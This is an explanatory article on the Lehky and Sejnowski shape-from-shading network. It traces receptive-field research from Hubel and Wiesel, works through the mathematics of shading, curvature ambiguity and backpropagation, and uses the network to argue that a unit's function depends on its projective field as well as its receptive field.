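# Projective fields and the shape-from-shading network: what outgoing connections say about a unit's function

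## Receptive fields, hidden units and the habit of naming a cell by what excites it

A neuron's projective field is the pattern of effects it has on the cells it sends connections to. Researchers also use the term for units in artificial neural networks, and it came from work on one such network. In the late 1980s Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski, then at Johns Hopkins University, trained a small network to estimate the curvature of a surface from the shading in an image. They proposed the term in notes for a neuroscience course, *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), and brought it to a wider readership in *Nature* with *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988).

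The term "projective field" was modelled on the older term "receptive field". A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input that excites or inhibits it, and by the 1980s physiologists had spent three decades describing cells in the visual system in those terms. Many cells in visual cortex respond strongly to a bar or edge of light at a particular angle, and researchers habitually called them bar detectors and edge detectors. The shape-from-shading network gave reason to ask whether such a name describes what a cell does or only what excites it.

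### Mapping a receptive field

Most of this vocabulary rests on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. Hartline had introduced the concept of a receptive field in 1938 for ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, applied it to the striate cortex, or primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cerebral cortex.

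An anaesthetized cat faces a screen, its eyes held still by a muscle relaxant. A sharpened tungsten wire in the cortex records the impulses of a single cell, which usually fires now and then even when nothing changes on the screen. The experimenter shines a small spot of light, typically about one degree across, for about a second at one place after another. In some places the cell fires faster while the light is on. In others it falls quiet, then fires a burst when the light goes off. The experimenter marks each responsive place and its type of response on a sheet of paper fixed to the screen, and the marks form a map of excitatory and inhibitory regions. The 1959 findings come from 45 cells, each studied for between two and nine hours.

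A good map of a cell's receptive field can explain its responses to many stimuli. One of the 45 cells responded weakly to a one-degree spot in the middle of its field and not at all to an eight-degree spot covering the whole field. An upright slit of light, one degree by eight, drove the cell strongly, but the same slit laid horizontally had no effect. All four results follow from the map, which showed a narrow upright excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on either side. The effects of light within the strip add up, so the upright slit, which fills the strip and misses the flanks, is the best stimulus. The horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancel, as they do for the large spot.

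Hubel and Wiesel wrote that "inhibitory" described the effect on a cell's firing and did not necessarily mean that any connection onto the cell was inhibitory, since a cell also slows down when it loses excitation it had been receiving. A receptive field records a cell's responses to stimuli, and several different wirings can produce the same receptive field.

Hubel and Wiesel discovered the importance of orientation partly by luck. According to Scientific American, a cell that had not responded to the patterns on their glass slides fired in response to the edge of each slide as they put it into the projector, and they studied that cell for nine hours.

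### Simple cells, complex cells and end-stopping

Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted a much larger sample of 303 cells into two groups in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. They called 233 of the cells simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight, parallel borders between them. The effects of light add up within a region, and light in an excitatory region counteracts light in an inhibitory one. One can therefore use a map of these regions to predict roughly how the cell will respond to a new shape. Both the angle and the position of the stimulus matter. Turning a slit by more than five or ten degrees usually abolished the response or greatly reduced it.

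Hubel and Wiesel used the word "edge" to name a stimulus, a boundary between light and dark falling exactly along the border between a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions. This was the best stimulus for simple cells that had only two regions, one of each kind, lying side by side. Only 17 of the simple cells had fields of this type. For most of the others whose fields they categorized, the best stationary stimulus was a light or dark bar. They left 117 simple cells uncategorized because they had studied these mainly with moving stimuli.

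The remaining 70 cells were complex. They also required a bar or edge at a particular orientation, but it could fall almost anywhere within a fairly large field. One cell responded to a vertical edge at any position across some 16 degrees, provided the bright side was on the left. With the bright side on the right, it responded only when the light went off. Small spots were of little use for mapping complex cells because they either had no effect or produced the same mixed response everywhere. The rules of addition and opposition that worked for simple cells did not apply, so Hubel and Wiesel had to try one shape after another. One cell barely responded to anything they projected, then fired vigorously when they held a strip of black tape against the bright screen.

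They suggested a hierarchy to explain the two types. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between retina and cortex, have small round fields. If several cells with fields in a row connect to one cortical cell, that cell will have an elongated field and respond to a bar along the row. If several simple cells with the same orientation but staggered fields connect to another cell, it will respond to a bar of that orientation anywhere within those fields, as a complex cell does. They called these schemes tentative and warned against taking them literally.

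Hubel and Wiesel found a further property when they began to vary the length of the line. Lengthening the line does not reduce the response of a simple or complex cell as long as the line stays on the right part of the field. Other cells respond less as the line extends beyond a certain length, and often stop responding altogether. Hubel and Wiesel called these cells hypercomplex, but the usual term now is end-stopped. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) counted 53 of them among 272 cells in macaque monkeys, along with 177 complex and 25 simple cells. They thought the counts of simple and end-stopped cells were too low. Simple cells are mostly small and hard to isolate with an electrode, and some penetrations stopped short of the layers where they are most common. In the early monkey experiments, Hubel and Wiesel did not know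 that there were any end-stopped cells, so they did not systematically vary the length of their stimuli. They could therefore have classified an end-stopped cell as complex because they had not shown it a long enough line.

### From "responds to" to "detects"

Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper sorts complex cells under headings such as "activated by slit" and "activated by edge", but it does not claim that the cells detect edges in the sense of signaling to the rest of the brain where objects end. Hubel and Wiesel speculated that complex cells might help an animal recognize a shape wherever it appears, or see movement. The first idea depended on what the complex cells might connect to, because it required a higher cell that collected their signals. They also noted that an experimenter searching for the best stimulus by trial and error could over- or underestimate its complexity, which would make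 the description of the cell's function less accurate.

Much of this caution got lost. Sejnowski and Lehky, looking back 25 years later, wrote that people had generally assumed since the 1962 report that the job of these neurons was to detect the boundaries of objects. The assumption was easy to make because edges are useful to find in an image and these cells fired when one appeared. "Edge detector" was also a convenient short name for a cell whose most effective stimulus, among those tried, was an edge, but it implies that the cell's firing serves as a sign of an edge for whatever receives it. Recording from the cell while presenting patterns shows how it responds to its inputs, but provides no direct evidence for that further claim.

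The physiologist Horace Barlow gave the clearest statement of the view behind the name in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* He put forward five propositions, which he called dogmas and which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. The first is that nervous function is best understood at the level of interactions between cells, not at a coarser or finer level. The second is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience and development match a cell's "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings. The fourth is that perceiving something amounts to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word can name.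 The fifth is that fast firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Under Barlow's fifth dogma, a cell's response is something like an assertion that its trigger feature is present, and its firing rate indicates the degree of confidence. On this view, anyone who knows what excites the neuron also knows what its firing means. Barlow was writing about neurons at a high level of the system, but it is natural to read a cell in primary visual cortex the same way and conclude that, because an edge excites it, its firing means "edge".

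In another formulation of the first dogma, which the vision theorist David Marr later quoted, Barlow held that understanding a cell's function requires describing the activity it transmits to other cells as well as its response to the influences it receives from them. In practice, physiologists with an electrode and a screen could study only the input side, so they named cells by what excited them.

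### Hidden units and backpropagation

An artificial network allows one to look in both directions. The kind that matters here is a feedforward network, in which units stand in layers and signals pass only from the input layer towards the output layer. Each unit does two things. It multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection the signal arrived on, and adds up the results:

E_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j

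Here s_j is the output of sending unit j, w_ij is the weight of the connection from j to i, and E_i is the total input to unit i. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The unit then passes the total through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

s_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−E_i))

Suppose a unit receives signals of 1 and 0.5 over weights of 2 and −3. The total is 0.5 and the output is about 0.62. A total of −4 would give an output close to 0, and a total of 4 would give an output close to 1. Each unit also has a bias, a constant added to its total, which acts as a threshold. Sejnowski and Lehky said the curve of output against total roughly matches how a neuron's firing rate rises with its input and then levels off.

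The designer of a network decides what the input units receive and what the output units should report, but training determines what the hidden units between them respond to. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented backpropagation, the method that made such training practical, two years before the shading network appeared in *Nature*. The weights start out small and random. The network computes its outputs for an example, and the procedure compares them with the correct ones. Each output unit's error signal is the correct value minus the actual value, multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve at that unit's total input. To get a hidden unit's error signal, the procedure multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum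 by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. Every weight then changes by a small amount, in proportion to the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's output. The cycle repeats with further examples, often many thousands of times.

According to Rumelhart and colleagues, hidden units trained by backpropagation come to represent important features of the task. One way to find out which feature a given unit represents is to present stimuli and see what excites it, as Hubel and Wiesel did with cells. The training procedure suggests also looking at the unit's outgoing weights, because the error signal reaches the unit only through them. What the unit comes to respond to therefore depends throughout training on its effect on the units after it.

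### What a network lets one see

In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel wrote that they would ideally establish the properties of a cortical cell and then examine, one at a time, the receptive fields of all the cells that connect to it. They had made a start in the lateral geniculate body by recording from a cell together with one of its inputs, but they judged the available techniques hopelessly inadequate for the cortex and relied on indirect evidence there. Their ideal experiment concerned incoming connections, but it was no easier to follow a cell's outgoing signals to all their destinations and measure the effect at each.

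A trained network avoids this problem because its weights can be read from a computer's memory. The shading network had just under four thousand connections into and out of its hidden units, few enough to print on a page. The experimenter can see which inputs drive a given unit and which outputs it raises or lowers, and can also test the unit with bars of light, as one would test a cell in a cat. The units are far simpler than neurons, however, and Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that models of this generation could not begin to reflect the complexity of the real visual system, with its feedback loops and lateral connections. But in a small network one can inspect both a unit's receptive field and its function, and so check how well the first predicts the second.

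In *Nature*, Lehky and Sejnowski defined a neuron's projective field as the connections it makes with neurons in later stages of processing. In an artificial network, a unit's outgoing weights also describe its direct effects on other units. But a wiring diagram of a nervous system does not show how strongly one cell influences another, and a cell's function depends on those effects. Lehky and Sejnowski reported that a network trained only to judge curvature from shading had developed receptive fields surprisingly like those of the cortical cells commonly believed to be edge or bar detectors. They concluded that it is difficult to deduce what a neuron does from its receptive field alone, and that one must also consider its projective field.

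## The task and the network: estimating curvature from shading

The network took an image of a small patch of curved surface and estimated how sharply the surface bent and in which directions. Curvature at a point depends on direction. A cylinder is straight along its length and curved around its circumference, while a ball curves equally in every direction. On any smooth surface, the directions of greatest and least curvature at a point lie at right angles, and the curvatures along them are called the principal curvatures. As Sejnowski and Lehky pointed out, these two numbers do not depend on the coordinate system used to measure the surface.

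An object's outline also reveals much about its shape, so Sejnowski and Lehky kept sharp boundaries out of the images. That left only shading, the gradual change in brightness across a surface as it turns towards or away from the light. They wanted to know whether one could estimate curvature from the shading in a small region without other information about where the light was.

### How curvature produces shading

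Suppose that a viewer looks straight down at a surface from far away. Let x and y be positions in the image, and let z be the height of the surface towards the viewer. The surface has the form

z = −(k1 x² + k2 y²) / 2

Here k1 and k2 are the principal curvatures at the center of the patch, and the x and y axes run along the principal directions. The surface is a bump if k1 and k2 are both positive, a hollow if both are negative, and a saddle if they have opposite signs. These surfaces are called paraboloids, and the network was trained on images of them.

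The brightness at each point depends on which way the surface faces there. One can describe that direction with a unit normal, an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to the surface. The slopes of the surface along x and y are p = −k1 x and q = −k2 y. Horn and Brooks, in *Shape from Shading*, a collection of papers on the subject, give the unit normal as (−p, −q, 1) / √(1 + p² + q²). For the paraboloid it is therefore

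n = (k1 x, k2 y, 1) / √(1 + k1² x² + k2² y²)

Sejnowski and Lehky gave their surfaces a Lambertian finish, an idealized matte finish that looks equally bright from every viewing direction. The brightness of such a surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction of the light. To find the cosine for two arrows of length 1, one multiplies their matching components and adds the products. If the light lies in the direction (lx, ly, lz), also an arrow of length 1, the brightness is

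I = (lx k1 x + ly k2 y + lz) / √(1 + k1² x² + k2² y²)

A value of 1 is the brightness where the surface faces the light directly. A negative value means the surface faces away from the light and is in shadow. The formula assumes a single distant light and a surface that reflects light equally well everywhere.

Suppose a bump has k1 = 0.5 and k2 = 0.1, and the light comes from the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), on the viewer's side and towards the top of the image. At the center, x and y are zero and the brightness is 0.80. One unit to the right or left, at (1, 0) or (-1, 0), it is 0.8 / √1.25, or about 0.72. One unit up, at (0, 1), it is 0.86 / √1.01, or about 0.86, and one unit down it is about 0.74. The patch therefore darkens on both sides, where the surface bends away quickly, and brightens slowly towards the top, where it tilts towards the light. The brightest point is at (0, 7.5), where the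 normal points straight at the light, so an image of only the middle of the bump would not include it.

### From brightness back to shape

Inferring the surface's direction from its brightness is much harder. A brightness of 0.80 at the center shows only that the surface there faces about 37 degrees away from the light, which leaves a cone of possible directions. Horn and Brooks explain that it takes two numbers to specify which way a surface faces, but each point of an image supplies only one measurement.

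According to Horn and Brooks, researchers first used shading quantitatively in the mid-1960s, to recover the shape of parts of the moon before people landed there. The material of the moon's dark plains reflects light so that one brightness measurement gives the slope in one particular direction, which is not true of ordinary matte surfaces. *Shape from Shading*, Horn's 1970 doctoral thesis, described a method for smooth objects in general. The method requires knowing how the surface reflects light and where the light is, along with some additional information to resolve ambiguities.

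Horn's calculation can start near a point of known orientation, such as the brightest spot on a matte object, where the surface must face the light. It then moves outwards in small steps, using the change in brightness at each step to calculate the next position and the surface's height and orientation there. The resulting track is called a characteristic strip, and many strips side by side make up the surface. However, errors accumulate from step to step. Ikeuchi and Horn (1981) noted in *Numerical Shape from Shading and Occluding Boundaries* that noise in the brightness measurements sends the strips further and further from their true paths.

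Ikeuchi and Horn instead worked on the whole image at once. They estimated an orientation at every point on a grid and repeatedly adjusted the estimates, looking for a set that varied smoothly and predicted the brightness in the image. They fixed the orientations at the object's occluding boundaries, where a rounded surface curves out of sight. There the surface normal is perpendicular to both the line of sight and the outline, so they could determine the orientation without measuring brightness. They tested the method in numerical experiments and on scanning electron microscope images.

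Both methods require knowing how bright a surface of each orientation will look, which depends on the lighting. Sejnowski and Lehky cited Ikeuchi and Horn's work as an analytical approach that made biologically implausible assumptions and was hard to reconcile with the nervous system. Horn and Brooks similarly thought characteristic strips were an unlikely scheme for a brain. Grid methods are closer to biology in one respect, because many simple cells with local connections could carry them out in parallel. The shading network had less information than either method, since it received an isolated patch with no occluding boundary and no separate information about the light.

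### A bump or a hollow

If the direction of the light is unknown, different surfaces can produce the same image. Reversing the signs of k1, k2, lx and ly in the brightness formula leaves the brightness unchanged at every point, because the products lx k1 and ly k2, the squares k1² and k2², and lz all stay the same. In the example, a hollow with curvatures of −0.5 and −0.1 under a light at (0, −0.6, 0.8) gives the same 0.80 at the center, 0.72 to the side and 0.86 above. Nobody could tell from the image alone whether it shows a bump with the light above it or a hollow with the light below it.

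Saddles add to the problem. In *From Shading to Local Shape*, Xiong, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2013) studied patches whose height is exactly a quadratic function of x and y, which include these paraboloids. They proved that if the principal curvatures differ in magnitude and the light is unknown, up to four surfaces can produce the same image. Reversing the signs of k1 and lx together, k2 and ly together, or all four gives the other surfaces. The possibilities for the example are as follows.

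| Surface | k1 | k2 | Direction of light | Position of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | above |
| Hollow | −0.5 | −0.1 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | below |
| Saddle | −0.5 | 0.1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | above |
| Saddle | 0.5 | −0.1 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | below |

Sejnowski and Lehky dealt with the ambiguity by restricting the training images. The light always came from above, and the two principal curvatures always had the same sign. The table shows why they needed both restrictions. Light from above rules out the hollow and one saddle, but the bump and the other saddle are lit the same way. In this example lx is zero, so k1 enters the formula only as a square, and its sign doesn't affect the image. Excluding saddles leaves the bump as the only answer.

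The same reasoning works for other directions of light. The lights for the bump and the hollow are always on opposite sides of the viewer's line of sight, so one is above and the other below, unless both are level with the viewer. The same is true of the lights for the two saddles. An image lit from above therefore always has one explanation as a bump or hollow and another as a saddle.

Sejnowski and Lehky mentioned some evidence that human vision also assumes light from above. They were less committed to excluding saddles. They compared the model's situation to looking at the world through a long narrow tube, and suggested that the restriction might become unnecessary if a model had to find a consistent description of a larger surface. An array of such networks, each processing a neighboring patch, could use information from the whole surface to resolve the ambiguity in each part.

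### How much a small patch reveals

Pentland (1984), in *Local Shading Analysis*, had already tried to recover shape from small regions, using the brightness at a point and its first and second derivatives across the image. Pentland proved that every image point has the same brightness and derivatives as some point on a Lambertian surface where the two principal curvatures are equal, as they are on a sphere. Treating the surface as locally spherical leaves exactly one combination of orientation, curvature, overhead light direction and overall light strength that fits the measurements.

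Pentland's method needs no occluding boundary and no prior knowledge of where the light is, although the uniqueness result assumes overhead light. But Sejnowski and Lehky wanted the network to report the direction of greatest curvature, which a sphere does not have. Pentland used further constraints from the surrounding region to judge whether a surface was flat, curved in one direction or curved in two, and whether it was convex, concave or saddle-shaped.

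A year earlier Smith (1983), in *Shape From Shading: An Assessment*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Smith argued that local shading determines at most the relative curvature of a surface, the ratio between its curvatures in two perpendicular directions in the image. The brightness formula shows how this limit arises. Close to the center of the patch, it is approximately

I ≈ lz + lx k1 x + ly k2 y − lz (k1² x² + k2² y²) / 2

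The second derivatives at the center are −lz k1² along x and −lz k2² along y. Neither depends on the sideways components of the light, lx and ly, and dividing one by the other cancels lz, so the ratio is the same wherever the light is. In the example the second derivatives are −0.2 and −0.008. Their ratio is 25, and its square root is 5, so the surface bends five times as sharply along x as along y. But the ratio does not show how sharply the surface bends in either direction, and because k1 and k2 are squared, it is the same for a bump and a hollow.

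The patch may also be tilted by an unknown amount, which makes its curvature harder to estimate. Kunsberg and Zucker (2013), in *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading*, counted five unknowns for a general patch, two for its tilt and three for its curvature. They had only three equations, one for each second derivative of brightness, so a two-dimensional range of surfaces remained possible.

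These results are compatible with the proof by Xiong and colleagues that only four surfaces are possible, because the analyses use different amounts of information. Smith, and Kunsberg and Zucker, relied on second derivatives at a point. Xiong and colleagues used the brightness at many points in a patch (a five-by-five grid is enough) and assumed that the surface was exactly quadratic throughout. This assumption is essential. Horn and Brooks wrote that infinitely many surfaces could produce the shading in an arbitrary patch if it contains neither a brightest point nor an occluding boundary.

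Every surface in the training set was a paraboloid, so a network that did well on that set would in effect have adopted such an assumption without Sejnowski and Lehky having to write it in as a rule. The four-surface result also depends on perfect measurements. Xiong and colleagues found that when the image is noisy, very different quadratic shapes can explain it about equally well.

### The inputs

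The network received the image through 122 input units, arranged in two hexagonal arrays of 61. The arrays lay one on top of the other, so one unit from each sampled every point. Each unit had a round center-surround receptive field like those in the retina and the lateral geniculate body. Light in the center of the field excited the ON units in one array, and light in the surrounding ring inhibited them. Light had the opposite effects on the OFF units in the other array. Neighboring receptive fields overlapped a good deal.

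Each receptive field was the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a standard mathematical description of such cells. A Gaussian is a smooth bell-shaped bump, and the Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives along x and y. A unit with this receptive field smooths the image slightly and then measures how much the brightness at the center differs from the average around it. It does not respond to uniform light or to brightness that rises steadily from one side to the other, because the effects of center and surround cancel in both cases.

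This choice made the task easier as well as more realistic. Sejnowski and Lehky noted that the input units acted as second-derivative operators and so tended to compensate for changes in the direction of the light. One can see this in the approximate formula, where the Laplacian at the center is −lz (k1² + k2²), or −0.208 for the example. If the light moves from the top of the image to the right-hand side, to (0.6, 0, 0.8), the pattern of brightness changes considerably but the Laplacian at the center does not change.

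This value doesn't depend on the sign of the curvature, because a bump and a hollow have the same squared curvatures. The sign does affect how the responses vary across the array. The next-order approximation gives a Laplacian of about −0.208 − 0.0168y near the center of the bump, so the ON units respond slightly more strongly above the center than below it. This pattern reverses for the corresponding hollow under the same overhead light. Any scheme for telling the two apart from these inputs must therefore compare units in different places, and it will give the wrong answer if the light comes from below.

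### The outputs as a population code

Each of the 122 input units connected to all 27 hidden units, and each hidden unit connected to 24 output units, making 3,294 connections into the hidden layer and 648 out of it. Sejnowski and Lehky could have used three output units, one for each principal curvature and one for direction. They chose a larger number of broadly tuned units because cortical cells typically give graded responses to several properties at once. They were reasoning by analogy, since no one had yet demonstrated cortical cells that responded specifically to curvature.

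The output units formed a grid of four rows and six columns. Units in different columns preferred different orientations. The top two rows represented the smaller principal curvature and the bottom two the larger. One row in each pair responded to convex surfaces and the other to concave ones. A unit was supposed to be most active when the surface's curvature and orientation both matched its preferred values, and less active the further either was from its preferred value.

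A single unit's activity is ambiguous because it depends on both orientation and curvature. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a unit prefers an orientation of 90 degrees, and that its activity is 1 for a perfect match, falls by half when the orientation is 30 degrees off, and falls to zero at 60 degrees off. An activity of 0.5 could result from ideal curvature at an orientation of 60 or 120 degrees, from an orientation of exactly 90 degrees with curvature far enough from ideal to halve the response, or from many combinations in between.

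A neighboring unit that prefers 120 degrees can distinguish these possibilities. If the curvature is ideal, this unit's activity will be 1 for an orientation of 120 degrees and 0 for 60 degrees. If the orientation is 90 degrees and the curvature is poorly matched, each mismatch halves its activity, leaving 0.25. The unit that prefers 90 degrees responds identically in all three cases, but the pair of activities is different in each. This is a population code, in which the joint activity of many broadly tuned units represents a value.

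Sejnowski and Lehky compared the way the network represents orientation to color vision. The eye has three types of color receptor, each sensitive to a broad range of wavelengths, so the response of any one type is ambiguous. By comparing the responses of all three, a person can distinguish a very large number of colors. Narrowly tuned receptors would have to be far more numerous to make the same distinctions. In the network, a surface with a principal orientation of 130 degrees produced the most activity in units with preferences close to 130 degrees and progressively less in the others along the row.

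The code worked less well for the amount of curvature. If a mismatch in curvature halves a unit's response, the surface could be either flatter or more sharply curved than the unit prefers. A unit with a somewhat different preference would resolve this, as a neighbor does for orientation, but every output unit preferred a curvature of either 8 or −8 in the model's units of measurement, and these are too far apart for the responses to overlap. Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that the model did not represent curvature well. They proposed adding output units with intermediate preferences, or sampling the image with center-surround fields of several sizes, but had done neither because both took too much computing time. The outputs therefore indicated the direction of curvature, and whether a surface was convex or concave, better than they indicated how curved it was.

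### Training and accuracy

The training set consisted of 2,000 images that varied in the direction of the light, the size of the two principal curvatures, the direction of the larger one, and the position of the surface's center within the image. The correct answer depended only on the curvatures and their orientation, so training favored weights that gave the same answer for any direction of light from above and any position of the surface's center.

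Sejnowski and Lehky trained the network by backpropagation, adjusting the weights after every image. Training took around 40,000 presentations, or about 20 for each image. By the end, the average correlation between the outputs and the correct values was 0.9.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the actual outputs rose and fell in perfect step with the correct ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so a straight-line prediction from the network's outputs would account for about four-fifths of the variation in the correct values. This is good performance for a network given only shading. But the correlation describes the activity of the output units and does not show the estimates' typical error in degrees or as a percentage of curvature. It can also be high even if all the outputs are consistently too large or too small.

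Sejnowski and Lehky trained the network many times from different random weights, and it always reached the same average correlation of 0.9. About 20 hidden units were enough, so the remaining error did not come from having too few of them.

### New images and other kinds of scene

With 2,000 training images and just under 4,000 connections, the network might have done well on its training set just by memorizing the examples. Sejnowski and Lehky reported that it also computed good curvature values for new images, so it had learned something more general. Their course notes do not give a separate figure for the new images or mention tests on other types of surface or lighting.

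We can predict some of the network's failures without testing it. A bump lit from below gives the same image as a hollow lit from above, so the network must respond to both in the same way. If it is well trained, its output will indicate a hollow in both cases, because it learned only from images lit from above. Every saddle lit from above also has the same image as some bump or hollow lit from above, and the output will indicate the bump or hollow. More training on the same kind of images would not correct these errors.

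The network's behavior is harder to predict on surfaces that are not uniform in color. Horn and Brooks describe how darker makeup on the side of a cheek can make it seem to recede more steeply. Many animals are lighter underneath, which counteracts the shading from overhead light and makes the body look flatter. A system that attributes all changes in brightness to shape will make mistakes on surfaces like these. The notes do not cover how the network handled surface markings, glossy surfaces, cast shadows or noise.

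Sejnowski and Lehky had not compared the network's accuracy with that of people, though they thought the comparison would be interesting. They noted that people get only an approximate idea of curvature from local shading and also use other cues, such as outlines. In experiments by Ennio Mingolla and James Todd, which Horn and Brooks summarize, viewers judged the orientation of surfaces in synthetic images of ellipsoids. The viewers did not need to know where the light was, and highlights and cast shadows had little effect on their judgments. Mingolla and Todd also found some evidence that people do not recover shape by a local method like Pentland's. The shading network also used a local method, so if they were right, that method could be at most part of how people recover shape.

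*Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* presents a later neural model for the same problem. Like the 1980s network, it works on each small region separately and estimates curvature without first locating the light. It produces a single number for the curvature of each region. Its designers built in the mathematical constraints that hold under any lighting instead of leaving them to training, and they found that its estimates were quite stable when the lighting changed.

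Large networks trained on many images paired with three-dimensional models can now produce a depth map of an entire scene from one photograph. In *A Theory of Shape Reconstruction from Heat Conduction and Shading*, Oharazawa, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) caution that these networks may do poorly on scenes very different from their training data. They describe the ambiguity of a single shaded image under unknown light as an open challenge. To resolve this ambiguity, they add a thermal video of the object as the light warms it. The spread of heat constrains the local curvature but does not show whether the surface is convex or concave, which shading determines in all but a few special cases.

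## What the hidden units responded to and what they did

Backpropagation had set all the weights in the shading network, so Sejnowski and Lehky had to work out afterwards how the network estimated curvature. They drew the weights of each hidden unit and looked for patterns. They also tested the trained network with simulated spots and bars of light. The training images had contained only smooth shading, with no bars or sharp edges.

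### How to read the weight diagrams

Sejnowski and Lehky published the weights from one training run as 27 small diagrams, one for each hidden unit. Each diagram shows 147 numbers: 122 incoming weights, 24 outgoing weights and the unit's bias. White squares show excitatory weights, black squares show inhibitory ones, and the area of each square is proportional to the size of the weight.

The incoming weights fill two hexagons in the lower part of the diagram, with the weights from the ON input units at the bottom and those from the OFF units above them. Each position in a hexagon corresponds to a position in the image, so the hexagons are much like the map that Hubel and Wiesel marked on paper, except that they show connections rather than responses.

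The two hexagons have to be read together because light at a given point excites the ON unit there and inhibits the OFF unit. A white square in the ON hexagon means that light at that point tends to excite the hidden unit. A black square at the same point in the OFF hexagon has a similar meaning, because darkness there excites the OFF unit, which then inhibits the hidden unit. If both hexagons have a white strip in the same place, the hidden unit responds to both light and darkness there, and responds more strongly to whichever has the larger weights.

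A rectangle of four rows and six columns above the hexagons shows the outgoing weights. Positions in this rectangle correspond to the grid of output units, not to positions in the image. Each column stands for an orientation, and each row for the larger or smaller principal curvature of a convex or concave surface. A column of white squares means that the hidden unit, when active, raises the activity of every output unit that prefers a particular orientation. A row of black squares means that the unit lowers the activity of the output units for one kind of curvature at every orientation. A single square in the upper left corner of the diagram shows the bias.

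### Receptive fields like those of simple cells

Most of the hidden units had oriented receptive fields with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, similar to those of simple cells. A few had circularly symmetric fields, and some had rather irregular ones. Lehky and Sejnowski pointed out in the *Nature* paper that nobody had previously associated the oriented fields of cortical cells with shading.

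Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988) reported in *Computational Neuroscience*, a review of brain models, that the pattern of incoming weights accurately predicted how a hidden unit would respond to simulated patterns of light. This is because the logistic curve always rises, so whatever stimulus gives a hidden unit the largest total input also gives the largest output. Hubel and Wiesel's maps had allowed similar but rougher predictions for simple cells.

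A unit can respond best to a bar even though it never received one during training, because its weights apply to any image. If the excitatory weights form a strip with inhibitory weights on either side, a bright bar along the strip will excite the unit strongly. We can infer little from this response about what the strip was useful for during training.

The hidden units resemble simple cells, but they do not become orientation selective in the same way. In the network, an input unit can excite one hidden unit and inhibit another directly, and hidden units have no connections with each other. Sejnowski and colleagues described several competing models of the cortical circuit, including Hubel and Wiesel's row of geniculate cells and models in which inhibition between cortical cells produces some or all of the selectivity. Drugs that block this inhibition partly abolish orientation selectivity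 in some neurons. Sejnowski and colleagues also said that they used the learning algorithm only to build the network, not as a model of how the brain learns or how orientation tuning develops.

### How smooth shading can lead to oriented fields

One can see why oriented fields are useful for this task by calculating how the input units respond to a simple surface. Suppose a ridge runs horizontally across the image, so that the surface curves only from top to bottom. Its curvature at the crest is k, and y is the distance above the crest. The light comes from the direction (0, ly, lz), above the viewer's line of sight. The earlier brightness formula then becomes

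I = (ly v + lz) / √(1 + v²), where v = k y

An ON unit responds roughly in proportion to the negative of the Laplacian. Ignoring the slight smoothing by the input units, and taking the second derivative of brightness along y, gives the response

R = k² [lz (1 − 2v²) + 3 ly v] / (1 + v²)^(5/2)

R is positive when the ON unit is excited and negative when the OFF unit is. The lz term in the formula is largest at the crest and falls through zero to negative values on either side. This forms a strip with flanks of opposite sign, the layout of a receptive field that responds best to a bar. The ly term is positive above the crest and negative below it, like a receptive field that responds best to an edge. Smooth shading on a ridge therefore produces both a bar-like and an edge-like pattern in the input units, although the image contains neither a bar nor an edge.

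The bar-like and edge-like patterns carry different information. If the ridge becomes a trough, k changes sign. This reverses the edge-like pattern but leaves the bar-like pattern the same, because the bar-like pattern depends only on k².

Two invented hidden units show the effect. Each receives input from three points in the patch: one unit of distance above the middle, the middle itself, and one unit of distance below. From top to bottom, the weights are 1, 0 and −1 for the edge-like unit and −1, 2 and −1 for the bar-like unit. The light is at (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the curvature is 0.5 for the ridges and −0.5 for the trough.

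| Surface | Input above | Input at middle | Input below | Total for edge-like unit | Total for bar-like unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal ridge | 0.186 | 0.200 | −0.072 | 0.258 | 0.286 |
| Horizontal trough | −0.072 | 0.200 | 0.186 | −0.258 | 0.286 |
| Vertical ridge | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

The bar-like unit responds differently to horizontal and vertical ridges but identically to a horizontal ridge and a horizontal trough. The edge-like unit responds differently to the horizontal ridge and the horizontal trough. Yet a physiologist who tested both units with patterns of light would find that both prefer horizontal stimuli, and might call one a bar detector and the other an edge detector.

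The real hidden units had 122 inputs and less regular fields, and they may not have divided the work in exactly this way. But to tell convex surfaces from concave ones, the network needed at least some units whose receptive fields change when rotated 180 degrees about the center of the surface. Reversing the signs of both curvatures in the brightness formula has the same effect as reversing the signs of x and y, so under the same light, the image of a hollow is the image of the matching bump rotated 180 degrees. A unit whose field is unchanged by that rotation responds identically to both.

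### Three kinds of outgoing connections

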